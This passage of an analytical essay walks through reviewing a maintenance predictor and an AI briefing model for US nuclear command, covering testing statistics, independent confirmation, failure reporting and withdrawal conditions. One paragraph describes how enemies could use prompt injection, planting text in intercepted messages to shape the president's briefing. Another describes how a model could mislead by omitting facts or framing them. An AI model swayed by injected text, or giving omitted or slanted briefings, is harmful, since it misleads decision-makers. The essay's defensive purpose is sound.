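Suppose 50 relay stations each break down unexpectedly twice a year on average, and engineers install the predictor at 25 of them. If it prevents 30% of breakdowns, those stations will have about 35 in the first year, compared with 50 at the others. Chance alone could produce that gap, but it would rarely produce the gap after three years, when the totals would be about 105 and 150. The sponsor can therefore promise a specific reduction in breakdowns by a specific date.

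The briefing model is much harder to test because alerts serious enough to involve senior officers are rare. There were only four in 1979 and the first half of 1980, so the evidence would have to come from exercises. If officers now leave out a decisive fact in 10% of exercises and the model halves that rate, staff would need to run more than 400 exercises with the model and as many without it to show the improvement reliably.

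Developers could replay thousands of recorded scenarios through the model alone to measure how often it invents or omits something, but this would not show whether leaders make better decisions with it. The Federation's memo calls for trials with operators in conditions as realistic as possible, including fatigue and pressure, though these are expensive to repeat. Such trials should also time the decisions, because some workshop participants feared that AI analysis would encourage leaders to decide faster, which would defeat the purpose of giving them more time.

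A model's good score on one task should not count towards its approval for another. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion piece by a former chief AI officer of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, argues that the Pentagon should approve models for specific uses, with statistical scores for each, rather than declare a model safe for government in general. A model that summarises supply reports accurately would still have to perform well in tests on missile warnings.

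### Step 3: independent confirmation

The maintenance predictor does not handle the evidence of an attack, and a technician can check its predictions independently by opening the cabinet and inspecting the part. The reviewer still has to look for a shared failure. If the program wrongly flagged the same part at two stations that back each other up, crews might shut both down in the same week. A rule against servicing both stations at once would prevent this, whatever the program recommends.

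The briefing model directly threatens independent confirmation because it would merge the satellite and radar reports into a single account. Lin describes the extreme case, in which software runs every step from the sensors to a confident recommendation to the national leader. Lin calls this "hardly reassuring", since the person who still decides has only the information the software supplied.

He also argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 test data for a real attack. That is probably true of software that read only the processed warning display, but software connected directly to the sensors might have detected, as the officers did, that the sensors showed nothing.

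A reviewer could therefore set two conditions. The model must receive sensor data that has not passed through the warning computers, and an officer must tell the president what each type of sensor shows before anyone reads out the model's summary. The second condition adds some seconds to the briefing but lets the president compare the summary with the sensor reports.

### Step 4: how failure would show

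The predictor's missed faults and false alarms end up in the repair log. If the program stops working, crews return to servicing parts on a fixed schedule.

That fallback can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. After several good years, managers might cut the stock of spare parts, and technicians might forget how to find faults without the predictor. Workshop participants worried about this loss of skill in nuclear command generally. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon study how AI affects essential military skills. For the relay stations, managers could switch the predictor off at a few sites each year and see whether repairs take longer than they did before it was installed.

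Officers might never notice that the briefing model had left out a sentence, though they would notice a crash at once. A briefing could also mislead them without a false or missing statement, since "fueling" and "preparing to launch" can describe the same image. Wolfsthal adds that presentation matters too, because a flashing red box is more alarming than a green one, though no fact-checker would mark the colour as an error.

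Lin wants any remedy for the worst failure to work independently of the AI. During an alert, the remedy would be an officer who has followed the original messages and can contradict the AI's summary. That officer must keep preparing briefings without the AI, or the skill will fade, as it would for the technicians. The remedy must also work before the president gives an order, because nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

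### Step 5: what rivals will see and infer

A rival would probably never learn about the maintenance predictor. If it did, it might conclude that American orders were slightly more likely to get through after an attack, which makes it easier for Washington to wait before launching and does not threaten the rival's own missiles.

The briefing model does not change any weapon either, but a rival could easily misjudge it. Workshop participants warned that states may assume the worst and believe that an enemy has connected automatic launch to its early warning. News that AI briefs the American president during alerts could feed that belief. Washington could publish a statement that the model is not connected to launch systems, but it could not prove this. Lin points out that inspectors cannot know what a computer does without seeing its code, and that a determined government could easily disguise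 that code.

Experts disagree about how far this rules out agreements. Lin thinks countries should not rely on them, while the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn human control into working safeguards. They conflict less over modest measures. The Federation recommends starting talks with confidence-building measures and shared definitions, which do not require inspecting anyone's code. But a reviewer in 2026 should assume that rivals will have to guess what the briefing model does.

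Rivals may also try to exploit the briefing model. The Federation's memo lists prompt injection, or hiding instructions in text that a model reads, among the threats. If the briefing model read intercepted messages or news reports, an enemy could write text meant to influence what the president hears. A reviewer could insist that the model read only reports from named government sources, which would make it safer but remove much of the reason for having it.

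### Step 6: what would reverse the decision

The sponsor and the reviewer should write down the conditions for withdrawal before the software enters service, when nobody yet has a success to defend. The operators would withdraw the predictor if breakdowns had not fallen after three years, if its advice led crews to disable two linked stations at once, or if an intruder used its data connection to reach the network.

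It would be reasonable to withdraw the briefing model if, in even one exercise, it made an unsupported statement that reached the president's stand-in and no officer corrected it. Even if staff saw no serious error in 100 exercises, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 exercises without an error. Staff cannot run that many, so the approval would always rest partly on replays without people.

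Evidence about one version of the model would also be less reliable for a new version. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that commercial firms largely drive AI development, outside direct government control, and that reviewers may no longer be able to assume they can test a system adequately. A contract could let the government keep the approved version unchanged, but the government would then miss later improvements, including security fixes.

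A proposal also needs someone to record failures. The Senate draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a similar reporting programme in the House version. The Senate committee would assign realistic testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. A reviewer should ask who will do the tests before accepting a promise of testing.

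Opponents should also state the conditions under which they would accept the proposal. A critic who would reject the briefing model whatever the trials showed is objecting on principle, and saying so saves time.

### Where reviewers would still disagree

Most reviewers who followed these steps would probably approve a trial of the predictor but reject using the briefing model in the minutes after a reported launch. The briefing model's mistakes would be more serious, leaders would have less time to catch them, and the trials could not show whether it helped.

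Some would object even to the predictor, because it needs a data connection to old equipment that is safe partly because it is unconnected. A cautious engineer might prefer more frequent inspections. But the House Armed Services Committee has proposed that the Pentagon try near-real-time monitoring in command and maintenance systems, and if such connections are coming anyway, the predictor adds less risk.

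The briefing model's serious defenders can point out that nobody has published how often officers brief badly under stress. If human briefers left out a decisive fact in half of all exercises, rejecting the model would be more dangerous than using it, and the sponsor would need far fewer exercises to prove that. Only the government can collect the figures needed to settle the question.

Reviewers would disagree about accountability even if the model proved more accurate. Wolfsthal notes that Congress often confirms or promotes the officials who advise the president, which is part of the system of checks and balances. A president can ask a general how sure they are, and the general is accountable for the advice afterwards. Some reviewers would give up a little accuracy to keep that accountability, while others would find that indefensible when millions of lives depend on the briefing.

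A narrower version might win over some people in both groups. The model could find and display the original reports behind each claim during a crisis that lasted days, while officers wrote the summary themselves. This leaves time for checking and keeps a person answerable for every sentence. Officers would turn the model off once satellite data indicated a launch. Reviewers would have to decide whether officers who had relied on the model for days could brief the president as well without it.
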